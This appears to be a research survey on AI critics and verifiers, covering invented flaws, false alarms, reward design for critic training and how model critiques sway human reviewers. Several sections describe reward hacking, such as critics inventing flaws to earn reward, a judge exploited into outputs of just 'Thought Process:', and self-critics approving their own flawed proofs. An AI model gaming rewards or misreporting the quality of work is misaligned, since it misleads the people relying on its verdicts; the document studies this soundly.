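### What rose from 0.85 to 0.96

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. The unchanged accuracy matters because a verifier could raise its average rating by reporting fewer problems. If it had done that on a large scale, it would have given too many flawed proofs a 1, making its scores less accurate.

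The rating came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied part of the training reward. Some of the improvement may therefore come from analyses that suit this particular meta-verifier, including any false claims it tends to believe. Ratings by mathematicians before and after the change would have been better evidence. (The meta-verifier itself learned from a score reward like the verifier's, so it too could have been right for the wrong reasons. That matters less, because only its rating affects the verifier's training.)

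The 0.96 average includes analyses that report no problems, which normally get a 1, so it isn't a precision figure either. If half the analyses had reported no problems and received a 1, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. How much invented flaws decreased depends on the share of analyses that reported no problems and on how many of the imperfect analyses mixed real flaws with invented ones.

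In later work, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a language model to compare the errors a proof verifier reports with a more independent standard, errors marked by experts. The model is instructed not to regrade the proof itself. It checks which reported errors match the experts' notes, whether the verifier found all the relevant ones, and whether it added false ones. The researchers also use this comparison as the reward for training verifiers. Unlike DeepSeek's rating, it directly penalises missed errors as well as invented ones. But it needs expert notes on every proof, and a real error that the experts overlooked would presumably count as invented.

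For pictures, a simple rule can do some of this checking. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) trains a critic to judge whether an image matches its description, and warns that a reward for the verdict alone is easy to exploit by guessing or following superficial patterns. The critic also draws a box around the alleged flaw, which a program can score without interpreting any text. Proofs have no equally convenient check, because a critic can point to the right line and still raise a wrong objection.

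### Repeating the critique and checking it

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and having experts score each new proof took longer. Shao and colleagues first gave the experts several analyses of each proof to work from. Later they automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses a proof n times.
2. The model checks each analysis that reports a problem m times. An analysis is valid if most of its checks confirm it.
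3. The software takes the analyses that gave the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a valid problem, the proof gets a 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give an agreement rate.

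An example with made-up numbers shows why the procedure needs both repetition and checking. Suppose each analysis of a flawed proof has a 20% chance of finding the real flaw, and each analysis of a sound proof has a 5% chance of inventing one. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten reports a flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 89% for a flawed proof

1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40% for a sound proof

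Repeating the analysis lets a weak critic catch most flaws, but it also makes a rare false alarm common. If a check then passes 90% of real flaws and 10% of invented ones, the chance that a single analysis reports a real flaw falls to 18%, and the chance that it reports an invented one falls to 0.5%. Over ten analyses, those chances become 86% and 5%, so the check removes most of the false alarms and hardly any of the real flaws.

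| Analyses per proof | Check? | Confirmed analyses needed | Flawed proofs labelled flawed | Sound proofs labelled flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 1 | 89% | 40% |
| 10 | Yes | 1 | 86% | 5% |
| 10 | Yes | 2 | 56% | 0.1% |
| 30 | Yes | 2 | 98% | 1% |

Requiring two confirmed analyses almost eliminates false labels, but with ten analyses it leaves another 30% of the flawed proofs with only one confirmation. Those proofs go to an expert or are left out of training. With thirty analyses, requiring two confirmations works better on both sound and flawed proofs than requiring one out of ten. The extra computing makes the procedure better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones, even though the verifier itself has not improved.

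The number of checks, m, works the same way. If a single check passes 80% of real flaws and 20% of invented ones, a majority of five passes 94% of real flaws and 6% of invented ones.

When most proofs are sound, a 5% error rate can still make many "flawed" labels wrong. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, the version with ten analyses and one confirmation correctly labels 86 of them but also labels 44 sound proofs as flawed, so a third of its "flawed" labels are wrong. With thirty analyses and two confirmations, that share falls to about 8%.

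All of these figures assume independence, which is optimistic when one model writes both the analyses and the checks, because it may make the same mistake in each.

False alarms also limit how strict the final search for a proof can be. DeepSeek's system keeps revising a pool of candidates until one passes 64 analyses with no reported flaws. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of inventing a flaw, only 4% of sound proofs would pass, and even at 1% only about half would. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems did pass all 64. The verifier can't have invented flaws in those proofs very often, though a search through many candidates tends to stop at one that passed by luck.

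### Paying for ratings or for better revisions

A reward based on people's preferences, like CriticGPT's, penalises an invented flaw only if the raters notice it. Most of the code in CriticGPT's training had a known bug, so a critique that found nothing would usually have ranked badly, and the model had few chances to earn a reward for leaving sound code alone. Even so, the training made spurious claims rarer.

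Another option is to reward the critic if its critique leads to better work. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model solve a mathematics problem, a critic comment on the solution, and the first model revise it. Since the answers were known, a program could check both versions and compute the critic's reward.

An invented flaw can earn this reward too, because any complaint about a wrong solution may persuade the solver to start again and reach the right answer. A complaint about a right solution may lead the solver to replace it with a wrong one, whereas a critic that reports no flaws presumably leaves the answer unchanged. The critic's incentive to invent flaws therefore depends on how much it is rewarded when an answer is corrected and how much it is penalized when a right answer becomes wrong.

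Xi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward. The first depends only on whether the revision is correct. The second is based on the change in correctness from the original to the revision. The third, meant to encourage corrections, is 1 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the four possible outcomes its own weight. The weights were used to train the model that receives criticism, so that it would be less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. But they could also train a critic, and the table includes them for comparison.

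| Reward | Wrong answer corrected | Wrong answer stays wrong | Right answer stays right | Right answer spoiled | Corrections that offset one spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct revision | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Bonus for correction | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ReCrit | 1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −1 | 1.45 |

The last column compares each outcome with leaving the answer alone. Under ReCrit, for example, correcting a wrong answer gains 1.1 and spoiling a correct one loses 1.6.

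Suppose half of all answers are right, and a critic that always invents a flaw causes the solver to correct 10% of the wrong ones and spoil 30% of the right ones. This critic lowers the solver's accuracy from 50% to 40%, but with the bonus for correction it still gets a higher reward than a silent critic. With any of the other rewards, the silent critic gets the higher reward.

Xi and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments on grade-school mathematics. The first two rewards made the critic too conservative, so the solver spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. The bonus made the critic too aggressive, and the solver corrected more wrong answers but didn't spoil fewer right ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

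To solve this, they trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded only correct verdicts. In the second, the critic earned 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. On a set of competition problems, a small model's verdicts were right 83% of the time after this training, compared with 69% for the best method that rewarded only revisions. The solver's final accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 46.1% for that method and 36.9% without a critic.

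The first stage has the same loophole as DeepSeek's score reward, since a critic that correctly judges an answer wrong earns the full reward whatever explanation it gives. The second stage reduces the reward for useless explanations, but Xi and colleagues measured verdicts and revisions, so we can't tell from their results how many of the critic's complaints were true.

A better revision doesn't prove that a complaint was true either. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model critique a larger one's answers on an instruction-following test. Given sixteen attempts, the larger model produced at least one correct answer 78% of the time without critiques and 91% of the time when it revised each answer after a critique. The researchers then picked one of the sixteen critiques at random and had the model use it to revise every answer. The figure was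 still 89%, although the critique had been written about only one of the sixteen answers.

The reused critique may have been general enough to apply to all of the answers, and revising gives the model a second try regardless of the critique. But a reward for better revisions is the same whether the critique was true, vague or irrelevant. Jin and colleagues therefore keep a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

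### Accurate verdicts with poor reasons

A model can judge solutions accurately and still write poor critiques. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model, keeping only those with correct verdicts. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, the share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 52% to 81%. Yet when the original model revised its solutions using the fine-tuned model's critiques, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%.

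Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed or superficial reasoning, or gave advice too vague to use. The 81% may also be less impressive than it looks, because a critic that called every solution wrong would have scored about 86% if the test solutions were right as rarely as the model's solutions in general.

They then trained the critic with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. When the critic correctly calls a solution wrong, it also gets a bonus equal to the fraction of eight revised solutions that are correct. A critic that never reports a flaw therefore gets 1 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones. One that always reports flaws, inventing them if necessary, gets 0 on correct solutions but 1 plus the bonus on wrong ones.

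This reward encourages critics to call solutions wrong because the bonus is available only for flawed work. If half the revisions would succeed, a critic earns a higher expected reward by calling a solution wrong whenever the chance that it's wrong is above 40%. DeepSeek's reward raises the threshold instead of lowering it.

The bonus made the critiques more useful. Tang and colleagues trained two critics from the same starting point, one for verdicts only and the other for verdicts followed by revisions. After revision, the solver's accuracy on the AIME problems was 19.6% with the first critic and 21.2% with the second. On a larger set of olympiad problems, it was 53.6% and 55.7%.

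They also tested the critics on ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The untrained model scored 50 and the trained critic 68. This score is better evidence than verdict accuracy that a critic isn't inventing flaws, because a critic that blames the wrong step gets no credit. But a critic that picks the right step and objects to it for the wrong reason would still get credit, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the revision bonus from that of the verdict reward.

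ReCrit shows that separate weights can help a model respond to criticism. The critic in its experiments was a set of stock phrases that challenged the answer, supported it or asked for another check, but gave no information about the problem. With a reward for the final answer only, a model with 9 billion parameters changed 3.9% of all answers from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong, so it gained almost nothing. With the four weights, the figures were 7.3% and 2.2%. A critic that invents flaws also does less harm when the solver resists unsupported criticism.

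The complete system, which adds a model that settles on the final answer, corrected 13.5% of answers but spoiled 4.6%, compared with 2.7% for the untrained model. Xu and colleagues report this version as the best because it has the highest final accuracy. Someone who cares more about keeping correct answers might reasonably choose the version without the final step.

### Critics that approve almost everything

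Training can also produce a critic that rarely reports flaws. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof generator to criticise its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

DeepSeekMath-V2 changed the generator's reward to 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a rating of the generator's self-criticism. The rating uses the same score and meta-verification terms as before. A generator that writes a fatally flawed proof and reports the flaw now gets a reward of 0.24, while one that rates the same proof as perfect gets 0. However, the verifier's false alarms can penalize honest self-assessment, because a generator that correctly rates its proof as perfect also gets 0 if the verifier wrongly fails the proof.

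Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Stepwise Think-Critique*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and criticise each step as it went. It first learned by imitation from about 5,000 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5. After this stage, it accepted 98.8% of its correct answers but rejected only 11.4% of its wrong ones. It marked only 4% of its answers as wrong, when about 27% were.

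Most of its answers were right, so a critic that approved every one would have given the correct verdict 73% of the time. The researchers then added reinforcement learning, including a reward for the correct verdict on the final answer. Like DeepSeek's first reward, this one didn't depend on the critic's stated reasons. A version trained without this critique reward improved only slightly.

| Training | Wrong answers rejected (recall) | Right answers rejected (false-alarm rate) | d′ |
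|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.4% | 1.2% | 1.05 |
| Reinforcement learning without a critique reward | 21.2% | 4.3% | 0.92 |
| Reinforcement learning with a critique reward | 42.6% | 10.2% | 1.08 |

Xu and colleagues summarise the improvement with an F1 score, which rises from 20 to 56. Their F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong answers, so a critic that approves nearly everything scores low. But d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, barely changes between the first row and the last. Most of the gain in F1 seems to come from a lower threshold for objecting, which also leads to eight times as many false alarms per right answer.

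The d′ values are approximate because the percentages are averages over five problem sets and each version of the model judged its own answers. For single steps, d′ improved slightly, from about 1.1 to 1.2, with another language model supplying the correct labels. Xu and colleagues tested only one small model and ran the training once. A critic that catches one wrong answer in nine may need a lower threshold, but the reward doesn't seem to have made this one much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

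## Asking models to explain and fix code that is already correct

The wording of a prompt can also change a critic's threshold for reporting a flaw, without any training. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of a small Python function and some code for it, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The models couldn't run the code. The more than 700 tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two public sets of short programming exercises, and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known bugs. Each task had a correct version and a buggy version, so the study measured both how often models rejected correct code and how often they accepted buggy code.

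Jin and Chen compared three prompts:

- The first asked only for a verdict, yes or no.
- The second asked for a verdict and a short explanation.
- The third asked for a verdict and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and corrected code.

The paper's "false negatives" are false alarms here. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval, verdict | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
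|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o changed the most. It accepted few buggy programs when asked only for a verdict, and almost none with the longest prompt. On MBPP, the number it accepted fell from 19 to close to none, while its false alarms rose from 184 to 451. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught, compared with about 19 on HumanEval.

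Half the programs in this test were buggy. If only 10% were buggy, GPT-4o's MBPP rates would give a precision of 23% with the shortest prompt and 11% with the longest, compared with 10% for rejecting every program.

Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama reject much more correct code, but it made Mistral reject less on all three sets of tasks. On HumanEval, Mistral also accepted 14.6% of the bugs instead of 6.7%, so it had become more lenient. The longest prompt produced a higher false-alarm rate than the shortest for every model on every set. With the longest prompt, Llama rejected 77.5% of the correct programs in QuixBugs and only 70% of the buggy ones.

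### Why the request changes the verdict

The models had to give their verdict before the explanation or the fix. Writing the explanation therefore can't have led a model like GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers, to reject the code. The request alone must have changed the verdict. In the longest prompt, both extra steps begin "If your answer was NO", which may suggest that the user expects a no. Jin and Chen attribute the effect to a bias towards assuming that something needs fixing. They also acknowledge that the longer prompts may imply a stricter standard of review.

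The models gave each verdict before explaining it, and the explanation sometimes exposed a mistake in the verdict. Another copy of GPT-4o checked whether the explanations supported the verdicts and found contradictions in 61 of GPT-4o's answers, about 2% of the total. In 93% of these, GPT-4o rejected the code and then defended it in the explanation. When Gemini contradicted itself, it usually accepted the code and then listed defects.

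If the order matters, a long prompt that puts the analysis first should do better. An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested two such prompts. The first had the model list everything the code was required to do and check the code against each item. The second had it describe what the program should do, then what the code did, and then compare the two. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was 48% when it gave only a verdict, 28% with the first prompt and 15% with the second. Across three models and three sets of tasks, the new prompts reduced false alarms in 14 of 18 comparisons.

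So longer prompts don't always cause more false alarms. But the 2025 experiments used only correct code, so a model that approved everything would have scored perfectly. The new prompts may have improved the models' judgment or just made them more lenient.

The rates also vary a lot between experiments. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval programs with the shortest prompt and 89% with the longest, compared with 26% and 73% in the 2026 version. Within the 2026 paper, Claude's rate with the longest prompt is 36% in one experiment and 46% in another. GPT-4o's increase of 47 points is much larger than these differences, but Claude's increase of 10 points isn't.

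### The reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted about 4,200 explanations for rejecting correct code by the main reason given. Four reasons account for 87% of them. To illustrate these, here is a made-up task: given a list of words and a number n, return the words that have more than n letters. This code does so correctly:

```python
def long_words(words, n):
    return [w for w in words if len(w) > n]
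```

| Reason | Share | Invented example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The function stops at the first short word." | It skips short words and continues. |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function should remove duplicates." | The task doesn't ask for that. |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "The comparison should be >=." | "More than n" excludes words of exactly n letters. |
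| Misread specification | 11.7% | "The function should return how many long words there are." | The task asks for the words themselves. |

The categories overlap, since someone who thinks the comparison should be >= may have misread the task. "Logic error" is also very broad, covering any general claim that the algorithm is wrong or leaves out a step. These claims often don't include an input that would fail.

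Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare. They fall in the remaining categories, which together make up 13% of the false alarms and also include imagined crashes and explanations too vague to classify. Most of the false alarms were therefore hallucinated flaws rather than nitpicks, and telling the models to ignore style would have prevented few of them.

Jin and Chen suggest making the model quote the part of the requirement that the code violates and give an input that produces the wrong output. Such an input would be the witness that Marro and colleagues require.

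Jin and Chen also checked whether the models that rejected buggy code had found the real bug. They had GPT-4o compare each explanation with the known bug type. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o's own explanations matched for 59% of the buggy HumanEval programs it had rejected and 71% of the MBPP ones. The other models' match rates on the three sets ranged from 38% to 75%.

These figures probably understate how often the models found the bug. In one published example, a function that counts digits has a loop that runs until the number is 12 instead of 0. The model's explanation identifies the faulty condition and gives the right one, but it still counts as a mismatch because it describes the bug as missing logic, while the official label is a wrong value.

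### Running the fix against the original

Because the longest prompt produces corrected code, a program can test whether the correction was needed. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this whenever a model rejects a program and supplies a fix. It runs both versions on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. What happens next depends on the results:

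- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix broke working code, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's own tests and has the model judge again, with the failed tests in view. After two unsuccessful rounds, the rejection stands.

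Suppose a critic claims that `long_words` stops at the first short word and rewrites it as an ordinary loop. Both versions return the same words, so the filter keeps the original despite the critic's rejection. If the critic instead changes `>` to `>=`, the new version fails any test that includes a word of exactly `n` letters, and the filter again keeps the original.

Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced the false-alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. It also let a few more bugs through. GPT-4o had accepted none of the buggy HumanEval programs, and with the filter it accepted 1.8%.

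This is a much easier test than a real code review. The correct programs are the benchmarks' own reference solutions, which should pass the benchmarks' tests by construction. Running those tests without a model would give almost no false alarms. The false alarms that remain after filtering presumably occur because a test written by GPT-4o was wrong or the model's fix was unusable. The filter would be most useful for code without good tests, where it would have to rely on the generated ones. The published rates combine both sets of tests, so they don't show how well the filter would work on such code.

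### Whether the requirements were too vague

Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. A task that says to return the longest word in a list doesn't specify what to do about a tie. A model that rejects code for returning only the first of two equally long words has added a requirement, but a careful human reviewer might raise the same point. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may reflect only one of several valid readings of a task.

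Vague requirements could explain why the false-alarm rates are high even with the shortest prompt, but not, by themselves, why the rates rise with the longest one, since the tasks and programs stay the same. But a vague task leaves more room for a strict reading, so the two causes may reinforce each other.

Models raise far fewer false alarms when the requirement is exact. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models 500 programming tasks in C and asked about one precisely defined property at a time, such as whether the program always terminates. Formal verification tools had established the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also in Jin and Chen's study, raised false alarms on 5% of the programs that had the property and missed 16% of the violations. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 raised false alarms on 2% and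 missed 8%.

No model in that study had a false-alarm rate above about 15%, but four of the 14 missed more than half of the violations. In 27% of the misses, the model identified the bug and then explained it away.

The exact definitions probably helped, but the prompts differed in other ways. They instructed the model to work through the code before giving its verdict, and to approve any program that had the property in question, even if it had other problems. Either instruction could reduce false alarms. The programs were also different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from clearer requirements.

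### Models and verifiers that accept too much

Most of the five models Jin and Chen tested were old by 2026. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Researchers have run related tests on newer models, but not with the same three prompts.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had models review finished changes to real open-source projects, and used hidden tests to determine which changes were correct. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had models judge the patches that coding agents had written for 250 reported issues, and also used tests to determine correctness.

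Results for reviews of mathematical answers are similarly mixed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic verifiers that provide rewards for training. One study used a language model to check answers to a set of competition problems, and another used AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised reward model for mathematics.

| Reviewer | Work reviewed | Correct work rejected | Flawed work accepted |
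|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Cuadron and Gupta) | Project changes | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Cuadron and Gupta) | Project changes | 8% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (Li) | Patches | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini (Li) | Patches | 13% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Li) | Patches | 10% | 66% |
| Language model (Gupta and Joshi) | Mathematical answers | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM (Gupta and Joshi) | Mathematical answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

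Li's figures are medians over the agents that wrote the patches. The rows come from different tests, so they are better for comparing which way reviewers lean than for ranking them.

Five of the seven reviewers accepted flawed work more often than they rejected correct work. GPT-6 Astra did the opposite, but it rejected 58% of the correct changes and 60% of the flawed ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which changes were correct. The two newest models in the table therefore made opposite errors, and both were poor at telling correct changes from flawed ones. Judging changes to a whole project is much harder than judging a short function, so it is difficult to say whether newer models would still react to Jin and Chen's prompts as GPT-4o did.

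AceMath-7B-RM's 2% may be partly due to an easy test. Researchers made the test's wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it checks and who built it. A program that compares answers with a key mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, for example because it doesn't treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Language models that judge answers mostly err by accepting wrong ones, but a model that writes tests for code can err towards rejecting correct code. In one study they cite, 62% of the tests that a model had written as repairs were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

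Problem difficulty also matters. One verifier in the survey, working without an answer key, rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Its recall also fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote the answers got stronger. Li similarly found that code judges accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents, even after he accounted for differences between tasks.

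A reviewer can also be more lenient towards answers that resemble its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers when they checked their own work or that of related models, and slightly fewer when they checked answers from unrelated ones. The correct programs in Jin and Chen's study were reference solutions, not the models' own work. If the same pattern holds for code, the models may have been stricter with these programs than they would be with their own.

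When a verdict is used as a training reward, accepting bad answers seems more dangerous than rejecting good ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers added random errors to the rewards for a model that writes code. The model scored 20.8 without errors. With the two error rates adding up to the same total, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were rejections of correct code and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad code. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more damage than random ones. In another experiment, a judge tended to approve answers that opened with certain stock phrases, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

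## What false critiques do to the people who read them

A false critique can waste a reader's time, lead them to reject sound work, or distract them from a real flaw. Suppose a programmer reads the false claim that the division in the `average` function drops the fraction. The programmer has to run the code to disprove it. A programmer who believes the claim might reject the function even if it had no bugs. A programmer who focuses on the division might overlook the line above it, which crashes when the list contains a `None`.

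Each harm needs a different test. To measure wasted time, researchers have to time people as they check claims known to be false. Measuring unfair rejections requires sound work, and measuring lost attention requires work with a real flaw that the critique doesn't mention. Most of the evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Eight critiques for every summary

Two years before CriticGPT, OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model on human examples to summarise what a text says about one topic, and to criticise such summaries. The test used stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each topic had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, deliberately planting a hard-to-spot flaw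 in one of them.

Paid labelers wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could think of and rated it from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Half of them worked alone. The others also saw up to eight critiques by the model, written at different temperatures (settings that control how random the model's word choices are). The software removed duplicates and listed first the critiques with the highest "helpfulness score", which is the model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would call a critique valid and helpful. Labelers could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of those they adopted.

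The model couldn't decline to criticise. The format of its input asked whether there were any critiques of the summary and had already answered "Yes", so the model had to come up with one even if the summary was perfect. One published example concerns an article on Bach's motets. Asked for three possible approaches to accompaniment, the model named a cappella, instruments that double the voices, and basso continuo. After the software had removed duplicates, three critiques remained:

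| Forced critique | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|
| It should mention that a cappella means without accompaniment. | 0.505 |
| It could be a complete sentence. | 0.038 |
| It could use pronouns more clearly. | 0.030 |

The answer was a complete sentence and contained no pronouns. A labeler judged all three critiques unhelpful. A reader would have known to doubt two of them from their low scores, but a ranking always puts some critique first, and the top one here was a nitpick.

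A separate score that estimates whether a summary has any flaws could be used to decide whether to ask for critiques. The Bach answer scored only 0.178, but a summary of a story about a world with an eighth day of the week scored 0.364, and a labeler found two critiques of it helpful. A cut-off of 0.4 would have withheld the critiques of both, including the two helpful ones.

The labelers' judgments, which the model learned from, weren't very consistent either. One of the two helpful critiques in that example was that the summary "could mention" a group called the Transitioners, but the labeler rejected another that differed only in using "should". In a third example, a critique with a score of 0.886 ranked second out of eight, and the labeler judged it unhelpful.

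Saunders and colleagues also used both scores to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. The score for whether a summary had flaws did this better than the helpfulness score of its best critique, however many critiques they sampled. They suspect the helpfulness score may favour nitpicks over severe flaws. This suggests that a high-ranking critique is not, by itself, strong evidence that the work is flawed.

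### More real flaws and more false ones

Because the flaws were planted, the researchers had something definite to look for. The people who wrote the misleading summaries checked whether the labelers had found the intended flaw and judged whether the labelers' other critiques were valid. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

| Misleading summaries | Labelers alone | Labelers with the model's critiques |
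|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Labelers who had the model's critiques found many more of the planted flaws, and their precision hardly changed. But they also wrote more critiques, so the number of invalid ones rose by about 70%. They added roughly one invalid critique for every two valid ones. That tradeoff is reasonable if someone will check the critiques again, but less so if every complaint lowers a score.

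The 71% covers only the critiques that labelers submitted, not the false ones they read and discarded. It also depends on the judgment of people assessing criticism of their own writing. Since every misleading summary had a flaw, these figures can't show how often the critiques led labelers to find fault with a sound summary.

Reading the critiques added little to the total time labelers spent. In an earlier trial, they spent 6.3 minutes per summary without help, 5.8 minutes with four critiques, and 6.3 minutes with eight. In the main experiment, labelers with help took slightly longer, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the number of critiques the labelers wrote. The suggestions presumably saved some time searching for flaws and added about as much time checking them. We can't tell from the total how long it took to refute a false claim, or whether labelers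 really checked the claims they accepted.

Checking was also fairly easy because the source was only a few pages long. In another trial, the model added quotations that supported its critiques, and the interface highlighted them in the text. This saved labelers a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much.

### Why a lower rating is hard to interpret

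The critiques made labelers harsher. Without them, labelers criticised 54% of the model's own summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6. With them, labelers criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. So for about a quarter of the summaries, the critiques seem to have led labelers to make at least one complaint when they would otherwise have made none.

If labelers report more flaws and give lower ratings after reading a model's critiques, they may have been overlooking real flaws, or the critiques may have persuaded them to complain about good summaries. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that, without planted flaws, they couldn't tell which had happened. Their only measure of quality was the labelers' opinions, which a valid critique of a poor summary and a misleading critique of a good one would change in the same way.

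In one published example, the question was what a text said about asynchronous programming, which lets a program do several things at once. The human summary said only that it was one of the methods Python uses to run multiple tasks. A labeler working alone gave this summary 7 out of 7. A labeler with help gave it 5 because it didn't explain how the method works, which seems fair.

The model's summary of the same text did explain how the method works, in three sentences. Again, the labeler working alone gave it 7 and the labeler with help gave it 5. The labeler with help adopted the model's suggestion that the summary could name one component, and pointed out two other omissions. All three complaints may well be true, but it's doubtful that they justify the same penalty as leaving out the explanation.

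Summaries are especially vulnerable to complaints about missing information because every summary leaves something out. Most of the model's critiques were of this kind, and among the labelers' critiques, minor ones increased the most. The ratings were also noisy. One labeler correctly reported that a summary had confused somebody's mother with their father, called this a critical error, and still gave the summary 7 out of 7.

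The researchers had first tried a different task, in which labelers chose the best of several answers. They treated the combined opinion of five unassisted people as the correct verdict. By this standard, human-written critiques made a single labeler significantly more accurate, while model-written critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been chance. The standard is imperfect because five people can share a blind spot. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the lower ratings, because finding more to criticise doesn't necessarily lead to better verdicts.

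### Where reviewers look

Another published example may show a critique drawing attention away from a flaw. A labeler working alone complained that a summary had a character walking to a golf cart when, in the story, she ran. A labeler who had the model's critiques didn't mention this. That labeler adopted a vague complaint about unnecessary information, which had a helpfulness score of only 0.16, and rated the summary higher than the first labeler did. But two people can easily notice different things by chance, so a larger comparison is needed.

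In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, described earlier, GPT-4's review didn't help developers find any more of the serious problems. The experiment's design also lets us say more about where they looked. The researchers planted 48 problems in six small programs, each written in both Java and Python, and compared 24 reviews in each of three conditions. The developers averaged about 11 years of programming experience and could run the code and its tests.

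| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Review listing the planted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

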